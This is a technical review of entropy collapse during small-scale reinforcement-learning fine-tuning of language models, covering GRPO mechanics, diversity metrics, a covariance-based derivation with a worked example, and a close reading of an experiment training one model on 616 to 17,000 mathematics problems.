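# Entropy collapse in small-scale reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models, and the effect of few or similar prompts

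## How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning works and how output diversity is measured

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, after pretraining on a large body of text has taught it to write fluently. In fine-tuning, the model answers a set of prompts, a reward scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Answers to the same prompt usually also become more alike. How few or similar training prompts affect the diversity of answers depends on what each training step does to the model and on how diversity is measured, which is not straightforward.

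### One step of GRPO

The model being trained is called the *policy*, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing actions. Here, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far.

Many of the relevant experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close variant. Each step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts. A group might contain eight rollouts, which usually differ because sampling is random. Each rollout then receives a reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a short program extracts the final answer, compares it with the known answer and returns 1 or 0. A rollout with a flawed derivation therefore earns the full reward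 if its final answer is correct.

GRPO next turns the eight rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

Suppose two of the eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt's rewards in that step. For this reason, DAPO, a widely used successor to GRPO, keeps only groups with mixed results (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Quantile Advantage Estimation*).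 According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), advantages become less informative as rollouts grow more similar, until training stagnates.

The last part of the step is the update. Every token in a rollout inherits the rollout's advantage, and the optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. To keep any one step from going too far, GRPO takes the ratio ρ of a token's new probability to its probability under the policy that wrote the rollouts, and maximises the average over tokens of

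$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With the common setting ε = 0.2, this term stops raising the probability of a rewarded token that began at 0.50 once it passes 0.60, and stops lowering that of a penalised token that began at 0.50 once it drops below 0.40. Clipping has an effect only if the trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts, because the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update. The number of updates per round of sampling varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* made one, while the GRPO baseline in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes eight.

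This objective often includes two optional terms. A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving its probabilities away from a reference model's, usually those of the model before reinforcement learning. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out.

The settings of these terms differ enough between papers that "GRPO" is not quite one method. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL coefficient of 0.04. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001 and a small entropy bonus. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) dropped the KL penalty. Comparing how fast diversity falls in two such papers therefore partly means comparing these settings.

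### Token entropy

The standard gauge of narrowing is token entropy. At a given position, if the policy gives token *v* the probability $p_v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

in units called nats. Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens. With probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 the entropy is 1.09 nats, just short of the maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 0.11. Raising *e* to the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is about 2.97 for the spread-out distribution and 1.12 for the peaked one.

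Training software averages this quantity over all the tokens of the sampled responses and logs one number per step. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, the average started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and settled near zero. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's record of reinforcement-learning runs on one or a few GPUs, reports that it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in a model trained to answer questions with a search engine. The literature calls such falls entropy collapse. The starting values are already low because most tokens in a worked solution are almost determined by the ones before them, so the average mainly reflects the minority of positions where the text could really go more than one way.

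Average entropy also depends on which prompts are included. Trainers usually log it on the training prompts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that such estimates carry over well to unseen data. Jin and colleagues instead measured the policy's entropy over the words of the prompts themselves. They found that it fell further on competition mathematics, the kind of material they trained on, than on general instructions. When the training set is a single problem, the logged entropy describes behaviour on that problem, and whether it applies to other prompts needs to be checked.

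Average token entropy differs from the entropy of whole responses, which is calculated by applying the formula above to the probabilities of complete texts. By the chain rule of probability, whole-response entropy equals the expected *sum* of the token entropies along a response, so it depends on response length. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, a policy that writes 100 tokens has roughly 10 nats of whole-response entropy, and one that writes 1,000 tokens has roughly 100. Training often changes response length, and then the two quantities can move in opposite directions.

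Neither number measures what kind of variety is present. Suppose a policy chooses between two different proofs with its first token, each with probability one half, and then recites the chosen proof deterministically for 200 tokens. Its average token entropy is 0.69/200, or about 0.003 nats, which would look like total collapse on a training dashboard even though the policy still produces two different proofs. A second policy that always gives the same 200-token proof, except for choosing between "so" and "thus" with equal probability at one point, has the same average token entropy and the same whole-response entropy.

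Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, make this ambiguity precise. For a right-or-wrong reward, they show that whole-response entropy splits exactly into parts:

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_{+}\,H(Y \mid \text{right}) + p_{-}\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong})$$

Here *Y* is the response, *R* is the reward, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer. When a policy improves from solving a problem half the time to solving it every time, it loses the whole first term (0.69 nats) and all the spread among its wrong answers. Neither loss is a concern. A loss in the middle term, the spread among right answers, matters only if it reduces the variety of solution methods, since the term also counts variety in wording.

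Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters under six objectives, on 8,000 problems each. Wrong rollouts had higher token entropy than right ones at every endpoint they compared, so average entropy should fall somewhat when a model simply makes fewer mistakes. One objective, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 3-billion-parameter model kept 83.7% of its effective number of distinct correct strategies. Each run used only one random seed, so the exact percentage deserves little weight, but it is high enough to suggest that a model with near-zero token entropy can still have more than one correct strategy.

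### N-gram diversity, Self-BLEU and Pass@k

Because of these ambiguities, researchers also measure the sampled texts directly. Jin and colleagues calculate n-gram diversity by dividing the number of distinct token sequences in a set of responses by the total number, for each sequence length from one to five tokens, and multiplying the five fractions. If neither response repeats itself, two responses with no tokens in common score 1, and two identical responses score one half at each length, or 1/32 overall. Repetition within a response also lowers the score, so a low score can reflect similarity between responses, repetition within them, or both.

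*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposed Self-BLEU, which scores each generated text against all the others and averages the results. The scores come from BLEU, a machine-translation measure of word overlap between a text and a set of reference texts, so a higher Self-BLEU means less diversity. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) notes that some researchers found Self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse, which it was designed to detect. Both measures compare only surface wording, so they overstate the diversity of one proof written in different words and understate the diversity of different proofs written in the same stock phrases.

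Jin and colleagues trained the same model under four settings of the entropy bonus, including a negative one to speed up the collapse, and sampled answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Token entropy and n-gram diversity rose and fell together over training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. So within one training run on one kind of task, token entropy is a decent stand-in for variety of wording. There is less evidence for using it to compare different models or tasks.

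Pass@k leaves wording aside and asks whether at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. The form in general use comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*: sample *n* responses, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. The group of eight with two correct rollouts gives a Pass@1 of 0.25 and a Pass@4 of 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The estimate assumes that the samples are independent draws from the model for the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out because people have misapplied the formula to test cases of a single program. Many papers report Avg@k beside it, which is plain accuracy averaged over *k* samples and so an estimate of Pass@1.

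Two policies with the same average accuracy can have different Pass@k scores if one produces more varied attempts. On a set of two problems, a policy that solves each problem on half its attempts has a Pass@8 above 0.99, while a policy that always solves one and never the other has a Pass@8 of 0.5. Repeated attempts help only where the attempts differ. Chen and colleagues found that their code model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. They also found that the best sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities during sampling, rose from 0.2 for Pass@1 to 0.8 for Pass@100 in one of their smaller models, because higher temperatures give more varied attempts. Pass@k figures taken at different temperatures are therefore poor evidence about training. Pass@k also needs answers that a program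 can check, which rules it out for most conversation and creative writing.

### What counts as small-scale

*DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 rollouts for each. From here on, "small-scale" means training on one to a few thousand distinct prompts for tens to about two thousand steps, mostly with models under 10 billion parameters. Such training can still require a lot of computation. To train on a single problem, Wang and colleagues copied it 128 times to fill the batch and sampled eight rollouts per copy, for a total of 1,024 attempts per step over as many as 2,000 steps.

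The number of distinct prompts in a training set is easy to confuse with the number of prompts per step. Xu and colleagues used 32 prompts in each step but drew them from a pool of about 17,000, which is very different from training on only 32 prompts in total.

Cutting the training set also makes each problem repeat more often over the same number of steps. At 256 prompts per step, the batch size Jin and colleagues used, 100 steps use each of 17,000 problems about one and a half times, and each of 616 problems about 42 times. Comparing runs after equal passes through the data avoids this, but the smaller set then gets far fewer updates, so entropy has less time to fall. Prompt similarity can also vary separately from prompt number, since 600 problems can span all of school mathematics or be variations on one exercise. Jin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of size and similarity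 by pairing random subsets with equally large subsets of similar problems. Few other studies have done this as carefully, and studies also differ in model size and family, so a difference between two papers' results seldom has a single cause.

### Repetition and noise

According to Verma, a model whose entropy is too low writes nearly the same thing every time. When entropy is too high, the model spreads probability thinly over many tokens, and its text varies but makes no sense. In Verma's experiments, the search model's entropy collapsed without intervention, and the output became incoherent when the entropy bonus was too strong. Wu and colleagues call an excessive rise in entropy "entropy explosion" and observed a milder form of it. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a loosened clip, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and accuracy later stopped improving, but the text stayed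 readable.

"Repetition" can mean that a policy gives the same sensible answer on every attempt, or that it loops, writing the same phrase within one answer until it reaches the length limit. Researchers have long associated looping with low entropy. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes it as a low-entropy form of degeneration, and *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) cites earlier findings that low-temperature sampling causes it. However, a policy can lose nearly all variety between answers without ever looping.

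It is harder to judge from reading gibberish whether a policy's entropy is high or low. Late in their single-problem runs, Wang and colleagues saw responses to the training problem turn into long multilingual nonsense with the correct calculation mixed in, while answers to test problems stayed readable. Such nonsense can come from a high-entropy policy or from one that produces the same text every time with near certainty, and the two can be distinguished only by measuring the probabilities. Other failures show up first in quantities unrelated to entropy. In one 7-billion-parameter run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Over the same steps, responses reached the token limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

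## Why rewarded updates narrow the policy, and why few prompts may speed this up

Verma explains entropy collapse as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of responses that earned a reward, which concentrates the policy on them. The policy then samples fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces an even narrower set of responses. For a simplified policy, a short calculation shows when a rewarded update lowers entropy. The explanation of why few prompts may speed up the collapse rests partly on arithmetic and partly on argument.

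### The covariance result

Take one context, meaning a prompt plus whatever the policy has written so far. The policy gives every option *a* a score, its logit $z_a$, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Differentiating the entropy *H* with respect to one logit gives $-\pi_a(\ln \pi_a + H)$. If every logit moves by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, the entropy therefore changes by about

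$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a(\ln \pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\ln \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a)$$

The average of $\ln \pi_a$ is $-H$, so the bracket is an option's log-probability minus the mean, which makes the sum a covariance. Entropy falls when the logits of already likely options rise most.

The next step is to work out how training moves the logits. The expected reward is $J = \sum_a \pi_a r_a$, and its derivative with respect to $z_a$ is $\pi_a(r_a - J)$, or $\pi_a A_a$, where the advantage $A_a$ is the reward minus its mean (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation). One step of gradient ascent with learning rate η changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi_a A_a$, so

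$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\ln \pi_a,\ \pi_a A_a)$$

There is a second form for the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move. It changes each logit by $\eta A_a$, and the extra factor of $\pi_a$ disappears:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\ln \pi_a,\ A_a)$$

Both forms appear in Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They adapted the general lemma from an article by Liu (2025), who also derived the natural-gradient version. People who train language models rarely use the natural gradient because it takes a lot of computation. But the second form is simpler, and Cui and colleagues built their remedies on it.

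The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The step is small enough for a first-order approximation.
- The optimiser is plain gradient ascent on the exact expected reward, with no clipping, KL penalty or entropy bonus.
- The contexts that the policy visits stay the same from one step to the next.
- Every context has its own independent set of logits, as if the policy were a lookup table.

The last assumption is far from true for a neural network, because all contexts share the same parameters. Xu and colleagues explain that researchers make this assumption because the exact entropy change is intractable to compute for a large model.

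The covariance can be positive or negative. It is positive when the answers the policy favours tend to be correct. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a model whose confidence already matches the reward will lose entropy, even with only one update per round of sampling.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "Name a noble gas" and the policy can only answer neon or argon, which are correct, or nitrogen, which is wrong. The expected reward is 0.9, and one expected policy-gradient step with learning rate 1 gives the following.

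| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 0.6 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.06 | 0.614 |
| Argon | 0.3 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.03 | 0.298 |
| Nitrogen | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.088 |

Argon loses probability even though it is correct and has a positive advantage. Softmax probabilities depend on how each logit moves relative to the others. The probability-weighted average logit change is +0.036, and neon's logit rises by more than that while argon's rises by less. Entropy falls by 0.0237 nats, from 0.898 to 0.874, and the covariance formula predicts a drop of 0.0238.

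If the grader had rewarded only nitrogen, every advantage would have the opposite sign and entropy would rise by about 0.024. So when training corrects a policy that is usually wrong, entropy first rises, then falls as the correct answer becomes dominant.

Most of the entropy drop in the example is harmless. In Yu and colleagues' decomposition of the entropy, uncertainty about whether the answer will be right drops by 0.027 nats, more than the net drop in entropy. They use the term "correct-solution mode collapse" only for a substantial fall in the effective number of distinct valid solutions, which here falls only from 1.89 to 1.88.

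But the loss accumulates. If the same step repeats, argon's probability falls to about 0.17 after 104 steps and 0.05 after 2,000. The reward does nothing to reverse this, because a policy that always answers "neon" gets exactly the same reward as one that alternates. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the RLVR objective itself, which does not depend on how probability is divided among correct answers. At a probability of 0.05, argon is also missing from about two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts, so it gets no direct reinforcement from them.

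With the natural gradient, neon and argon both gain probability, their ratio stays at two to one, and entropy levels off at 0.64 nats instead of falling towards zero. The loss of a correct answer in this example therefore comes entirely from the factor $\pi_a$, which gives likely answers larger updates than equally good unlikely ones.

### Positive and negative advantages

Jin and colleagues explain the collapse more simply, attributing it to tokens with positive advantages. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its logit and lowers all the others. The policy samples likely tokens most often, so they receive most of the increases. A negative advantage lowers the logit of the sampled token, which is usually a likely one, and raises the others.

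They tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose token entropy on training prompts was 0.37 nats before training. Entropy ended at 0.018 with ordinary GRPO using four updates per round of sampling, at 0.015 with training only on tokens with advantages of zero or above, and at 0.88 with training only on tokens with advantages of zero or below. The gap between the last two results leaves little doubt about the direction of the effect in this model.

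The sign of the advantage does not by itself determine whether entropy rises or falls. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that when a single logit changes, the effect also depends on whether the token's probability is above or below $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the current entropy. Rewarding a token above that threshold lowers entropy, rewarding one below it raises entropy, and penalties do the reverse. In the noble-gas example, the threshold is 0.41. A full gradient step also changes the other logits, which shifts the threshold somewhat. Under their formula for that case, rewarding neon lowers entropy by 0.008 nats on average, rewarding argon raises it by 0.006, and penalising nitrogen lowers it by 0.021. Most of the fall therefore comes from the negative advantage on nitrogen, because that wrong answer was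 rare and the probability it lost went mainly to neon.

Long written solutions may differ from this three-way choice, which would reconcile the findings. Most tokens in a wrong solution had high probability under the policy, so penalising them usually spreads probability out. But when Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on tokens with non-positive advantages, the average probability it gave to its own responses rose, for both correct and incorrect ones.

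*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical formula to explain why collapse is easier to start than to reverse. Widening the policy's distribution usually requires rewarding unlikely tokens, but the policy seldom samples those, and it samples them even less as it narrows.

### Tests of the formula in real training

The evidence on whether the covariance tracks entropy is mixed. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one update per round of sampling and recorded the covariance at every step, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance was large and positive early in training, when entropy was falling fast, then settled at a lower level without turning negative. The covariance and entropy curves had very similar shapes. The covariance was also higher on prompts the model usually answered correctly than on hard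 ones, which fits the idea that a policy narrows only when its most likely answers are right.

Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with individual tokens, in five training settings. They compared the entropy change at each step with the covariance at that step and found only weak rank correlations for both forms of the formula. They suggest this is because the theory assumes plain gradient ascent, while real runs use AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update according to its recent gradients.

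These findings are compatible if the covariance explains the general downward drift but not the noisy movement from one step to the next. Two later papers got better agreement by using formulas that include the probability corrections for a single sampled token. Zhang and colleagues' predictor aligned closely with the measured entropy change. Xu and colleagues added up the predicted changes over all tokens. The total was strongly negative during the first 50 steps, then approached zero as entropy levelled off. The formula therefore predicts the direction of entropy change reasonably well but forecasts individual steps poorly.

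A small fraction of tokens accounts for much of the effect. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured an average covariance contribution of 0.003 across all tokens and 5.65 across the top 0.02%.

### How often each prompt comes back

A run of 500 steps with 128 prompts per step has 64,000 prompt uses in total. The reuse factor, the number of times each distinct prompt is used, is that total divided by the number of distinct prompts. The last column of the table shows the noble-gas example after its step is repeated once per use.

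| Distinct prompts | Uses of each prompt | Rollouts for each prompt, at 8 per use | Argon's probability after that many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | about 4 | about 30 | 0.29 |
| 616 | about 104 | about 830 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 64,000 | 512,000 | 0.01 |

The reuse factors are exact, but the last column is only an illustration. Its learning rate of 1 is arbitrary, and a real trainer averages the 128 prompts in a batch into a shared update, so one use moves the policy much less than a full step. With a single prompt, the 64,000 uses amount to only 500 rounds of sampling and updating, but every round trains on the same problem, whereas a large set would spread the training over thousands of problems.

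Reusing a prompt also differs from reusing its rollouts, because the policy generates new responses each time the prompt comes back. Petrenko and colleagues argue that several updates from one set of responses amplify collapse, because the policy moves further between rounds of sampling. In Jin and colleagues' runs on the full 17,000 problems, going from one update per set of responses to four lowered the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. Policies in two experiments with the same reuse factor can therefore narrow at very different speeds.

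The damage from reusing prompts is reduced once the policy masters them, because a group in which every rollout is correct gives no reward gradient. If the policy solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all correct or all wrong. At 90% accuracy, 43% of groups are all correct, and at 99% accuracy, 92% are. A mastered prompt therefore mostly stops contributing, and a small set reaches this point sooner because each prompt gets more practice. In the table, argon loses 0.13 in the first 104 steps and only another 0.12 in the next 1,900.

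Vanishing gradients limit this narrowing less than they appear to, for three reasons. First, a batch that contains 128 copies of one problem, each with its own group of eight rollouts, still has about ten groups with both correct and wrong rollouts at 99% accuracy, so some gradient remains until the policy almost never fails. Second, GRPO enlarges the remaining gradient by dividing by the standard deviation. In a group with seven correct rollouts and one wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one gets +0.38. Third, when the gradient vanishes, the policy stops changing but does not regain the variety it has lost. At that stage, only a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, if the trainer uses one, would push towards a wider distribution.

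When all sampled answers to a problem get the same reward, they give no reward gradient, which limits learning as well as narrowing. With a large prompt set, a trainer can discard these groups and fill the batch with problems the policy has not mastered. This isn't possible with only one problem, and if the policy never solved it, there would be no reward gradient from the start.

The timing also seems to depend on prompt difficulty. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* cites an analysis in which easy prompts with high success rates drove the strongest concentration among correct answers, in line with Cui and colleagues' finding of higher covariance on easy prompts. These results suggest that the policy narrows fastest on a repeated prompt when it usually, but not always, solves it. Training on a small set would then move the policy through that stage faster on each prompt. This reading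 is plausible, but no derivation establishes it.

### From training prompts to unseen ones

Narrowing on a few training problems would matter little if it did not spread to other prompts. It cannot spread in the lookup-table policy, because an update to one context leaves all the others unchanged. Assuming such a policy makes the covariance result simple, but it also means the result cannot show how training on one prompt narrows the policy on another.

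Petrenko and colleagues drop that assumption and let all options share parameters. Their formula describes a single context, but the same first-order expansion works for two. Let *s* be a context in training and *s′* any other context, and let *u* be the gradient of an option's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. Then an update on *s* changes the entropy at *s′* by about

$$\Delta H(s') \approx -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\,L(s',a')\,u(s,a)\cdot u(s',a')\big]$$

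where *a* and *a′* are options sampled in the two contexts, and *L* is the log-probability of *a′* minus its mean. The dot product measures how far a parameter change that favours *a* in the training context also favours *a′* in the other one. If rewarded options in training tend to share gradient directions with options that are already likely elsewhere, entropy falls elsewhere too. If the gradients are unrelated, nothing happens. The formula follows from calculus, but only measurement can show which case holds for a real model.

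There is good evidence that narrowing spreads among problems of the same kind. Entropy fell sharply in Xu and colleagues' first 50 steps, which at 32 prompts per step covered at most 1,600 problems, less than a tenth of their set. A trainer normally works through the whole set before repeating any problem, and it logs entropy on responses written before it trains on that batch. The logged fall was therefore on problems the policy had not yet practised. Collapse evidently happens without repetition, so a small prompt set can at most speed it up or deepen it.

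The fall in entropy seems to spread less strongly to other kinds of prompt. Jin and colleagues measured a smaller fall over the words of general instructions, which also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But entropy over the words of a prompt is only indirect evidence of how varied the answers are.

Stock phrasing is one likely way that narrowing spreads from one prompt to others. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training prompts at successive stages of training. Responses to the same prompt became more alike in wording, logic and meaning, and the pooled responses to all 300 prompts also became less varied in wording. Zhang and colleagues found that the tokens whose updates lower entropy most are often formulaic ones such as "find", "values" and "final". Such words appear in answers to almost any mathematics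 problem, so reinforcing them on one prompt could easily reinforce them on many others.

By the same reasoning, similarity among prompts may make their effective number smaller than their actual number. Six hundred variations on one exercise would probably produce gradients that point in similar directions, so their updates would add up almost as if the trainer had repeated a single problem. With six hundred problems from all over mathematics, the gradients would be less aligned, and some of their effects might cancel. The argument is plausible, but it still needs measurements of how gradients align across prompts of varying similarity.

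The 2026 analyses by Wang, Xie and colleagues, Petrenko and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues do not supply that step. Their entropy formulas apply to individual token positions, or to sums over them, and contain no term for the number of distinct prompts or the similarity between them. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured in experiments that change only the prompt set.

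## One model trained on 616 to 17,000 problems

Jin and colleagues came closest to an experiment that changes only the prompt set. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO eleven times using the same settings, once on all of DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems, and ten times on subsets of it. The subsets come in five sizes, from 616 to 10,001 problems, with one subset of similar problems and one random sample at each size. This design tests the effect of the number of problems across sizes and the effect of similarity within each size.

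### How the experiment worked

To group similar problems, Jin and colleagues fed each one to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the vectors that the model's last layer produced for its tokens. Each average is a point, and related problems usually have points close together. They then used k-means to sort the points into 1,000 clusters. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

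The narrow subsets consist of the largest clusters, so each one includes all the smaller narrow subsets. The 9 largest clusters contain 616 problems, the 21 largest contain 1,246, the 49 largest contain 2,538, the 112 largest contain 5,031, and the 281 largest contain 10,001.

The narrow and random subsets differ much more at 616 problems than at 10,001. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) counts 17,391 distinct problems in the collection, so a random sample of 616 should draw on roughly 400 clusters instead of 9 and share only about 22 problems with the narrow subset. At 10,001, the two subsets share more than half their problems, so comparing them could hardly reveal a large effect of similarity even if one existed. Jin and colleagues also chose clusters by size, not by how similar the problems within them were, and assumed without measuring it that the resulting subsets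 were less varied.

Each training step used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt. The full-data run is also the paper's baseline with one update per round of sampling, so the subset runs presumably made one update too. The paper doesn't state how many steps or epochs the subset runs lasted. Jin and colleagues' training curves for their other runs extend to about 400 steps, and identical settings would imply the same length here. If every run instead made the same number of passes through its data, the 616-problem runs would have lasted only about 14 steps. Entropy in those runs fell to a quarter of the full-data level or lower, which could hardly have happened in so few steps.

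The table assumes 400 steps. In each pair of results, the narrow subset comes first. Avg@64 and Pass@64 are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Distinct problems | Uses of each problem | Final token entropy (nats) | Avg@64 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 17,000 (full set) | 6 | 0.118 | 44.12 | 74.39 |
| 10,001 | 10 | 0.114 / 0.118 | 44.28 / 44.07 | 73.28 / 73.53 |
| 5,031 | 20 | 0.107 / 0.100 | 43.12 / 43.30 | 73.91 / 74.83 |
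| 2,538 | 40 | 0.087 / 0.104 | 43.28 / 43.22 | 75.06 / 75.31 |
| 1,246 | 82 | 0.086 / 0.090 | 43.97 / 44.14 | 71.99 / 75.13 |
| 616 | 166 | 0.024 / 0.029 | 45.13 / 41.20 | 69.63 / 71.83 |

Before training, the model scored 20.40% on Avg@64 and 68.35% on Pass@64.

### The drop below 1,246 problems

The number of problems makes little difference to entropy over most of the range. Cutting the full set fourteenfold, to 1,246 problems, lowers final entropy by about a quarter. Halving that to 616 lowers the remaining entropy by about 70%, which is roughly two-thirds of the total drop.

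Jin and colleagues report only one run per subset, and each entropy figure mostly reflects the last five steps, which get 92% of the weight in their smoothing. The effect of subset size at the bottom of the range is still probably real, because entropy dropped by almost exactly the same amount in the two smallest runs, which used sets of problems with very little overlap.

The effect of cutting the prompt set looks smaller in absolute terms than in relative terms. Training on the full set lowered entropy by 0.25 nats from an initial 0.37, and cutting the set to 616 problems lowered it by only another 0.09, so most of the absolute drop occurred even with the full set. In relative terms, full-data training divided entropy by about three, and the cut to 616 divided it again by four or five. When Jin and colleagues kept the full set but made two updates per round of sampling instead of one, the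 change had about the same effect as cutting the set, and entropy ended at 0.023 nats.

Entropy was measured on responses to each run's own training prompts, which complicates comparison between runs. By the end, a policy trained on 616 problems had already practised each one about 160 times. Yu and colleagues found that wrong rollouts tend to have higher token entropy, so a policy that has learned to solve its training problems will show low entropy on them even if its behaviour on other prompts is unchanged. Measuring all eleven policies on the same unseen prompts would have shown how much of the entropy gap comes from this effect.

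The benchmark scores suggest that at least some of the narrowing carried over. Pass@64 on IF-Eval, an instruction-following test that has little to do with mathematics, was 80.5% before training. It was 72.9% after training on the full set, 70.3% after the random 616 problems, and 67.8% after the narrow 616, the lowest of the eleven runs.

### The effect of similarity

Jin and colleagues conclude that lower data diversity intensifies entropy collapse. The two smallest subsets support this if diversity means the number of problems, but the entropy figures are only weak evidence that collapse is worse when the problems are more alike.

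The narrow subset has lower entropy than the random subset at four of the five sizes, and higher entropy at 5,031 problems. If similarity had no effect, the narrow subset would still have lower entropy at four or more sizes about 19% of the time. The average gap is 0.0045 nats. For comparison, entropy among the random subsets rises by 0.004 nats when the number of problems falls from 5,031 to 2,538. This is the opposite of the expected effect of size, so it gives some idea of the noise. The largest gap, 0.017 nats, is at 2,538 problems, although the subsets differ most in composition at 616, where the gap is only 0.005 nats. The gap at 616 is 18% in relative terms, but still much smaller than the effect of halving the set.

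The pass@64 results are more consistent, a pattern Jin and colleagues do not discuss. Policies trained on the narrow subset score lower at all five sizes, by less than one point at the three larger sizes and by two or three points at the two smaller ones. If the runs were independent, all five differences would fall in this direction by chance about 3% of the time, but the runs are not fully independent because the subsets are nested. The benchmarks are also small. The whole 3.1-point gap at 1,246 problems comes from AIME 2025, where the policy trained on the narrow subset solved 11 of 30 problems and the other policy solved 17. Similar prompts may well reduce the range of problems a policy can solve without much effect on its token entropy, but it would take repeated runs to be confident of this.

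### What happened to accuracy

The paper's most surprising claim is that a model trained on about 600 problems performs comparably to one trained on 17,000. This is true of average accuracy for the narrow subset, which was 45.13%, against 44.12% for the 17,000 problems. The lead is not good evidence that the smaller set is better, because it shrinks from 1.0 points to 0.5 without AIME 2025, the benchmark Jin and colleagues also used to choose each run's best checkpoint.

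The random subset of 616 problems did worse, scoring 2.9 points below the full set. Most of the gap is on MATH500 and Minerva, two broad collections of mathematics and science questions. This result is unusual, because the narrow and random subsets score within about 0.2 points of each other at every other size. The cause could be random variation, the particular problems or the choice of checkpoint, and it is hard to tell which.

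The entropy and scores in a row of the table may also describe different policies, because the entropy is from the last step and the scores are from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025, which may be much earlier.

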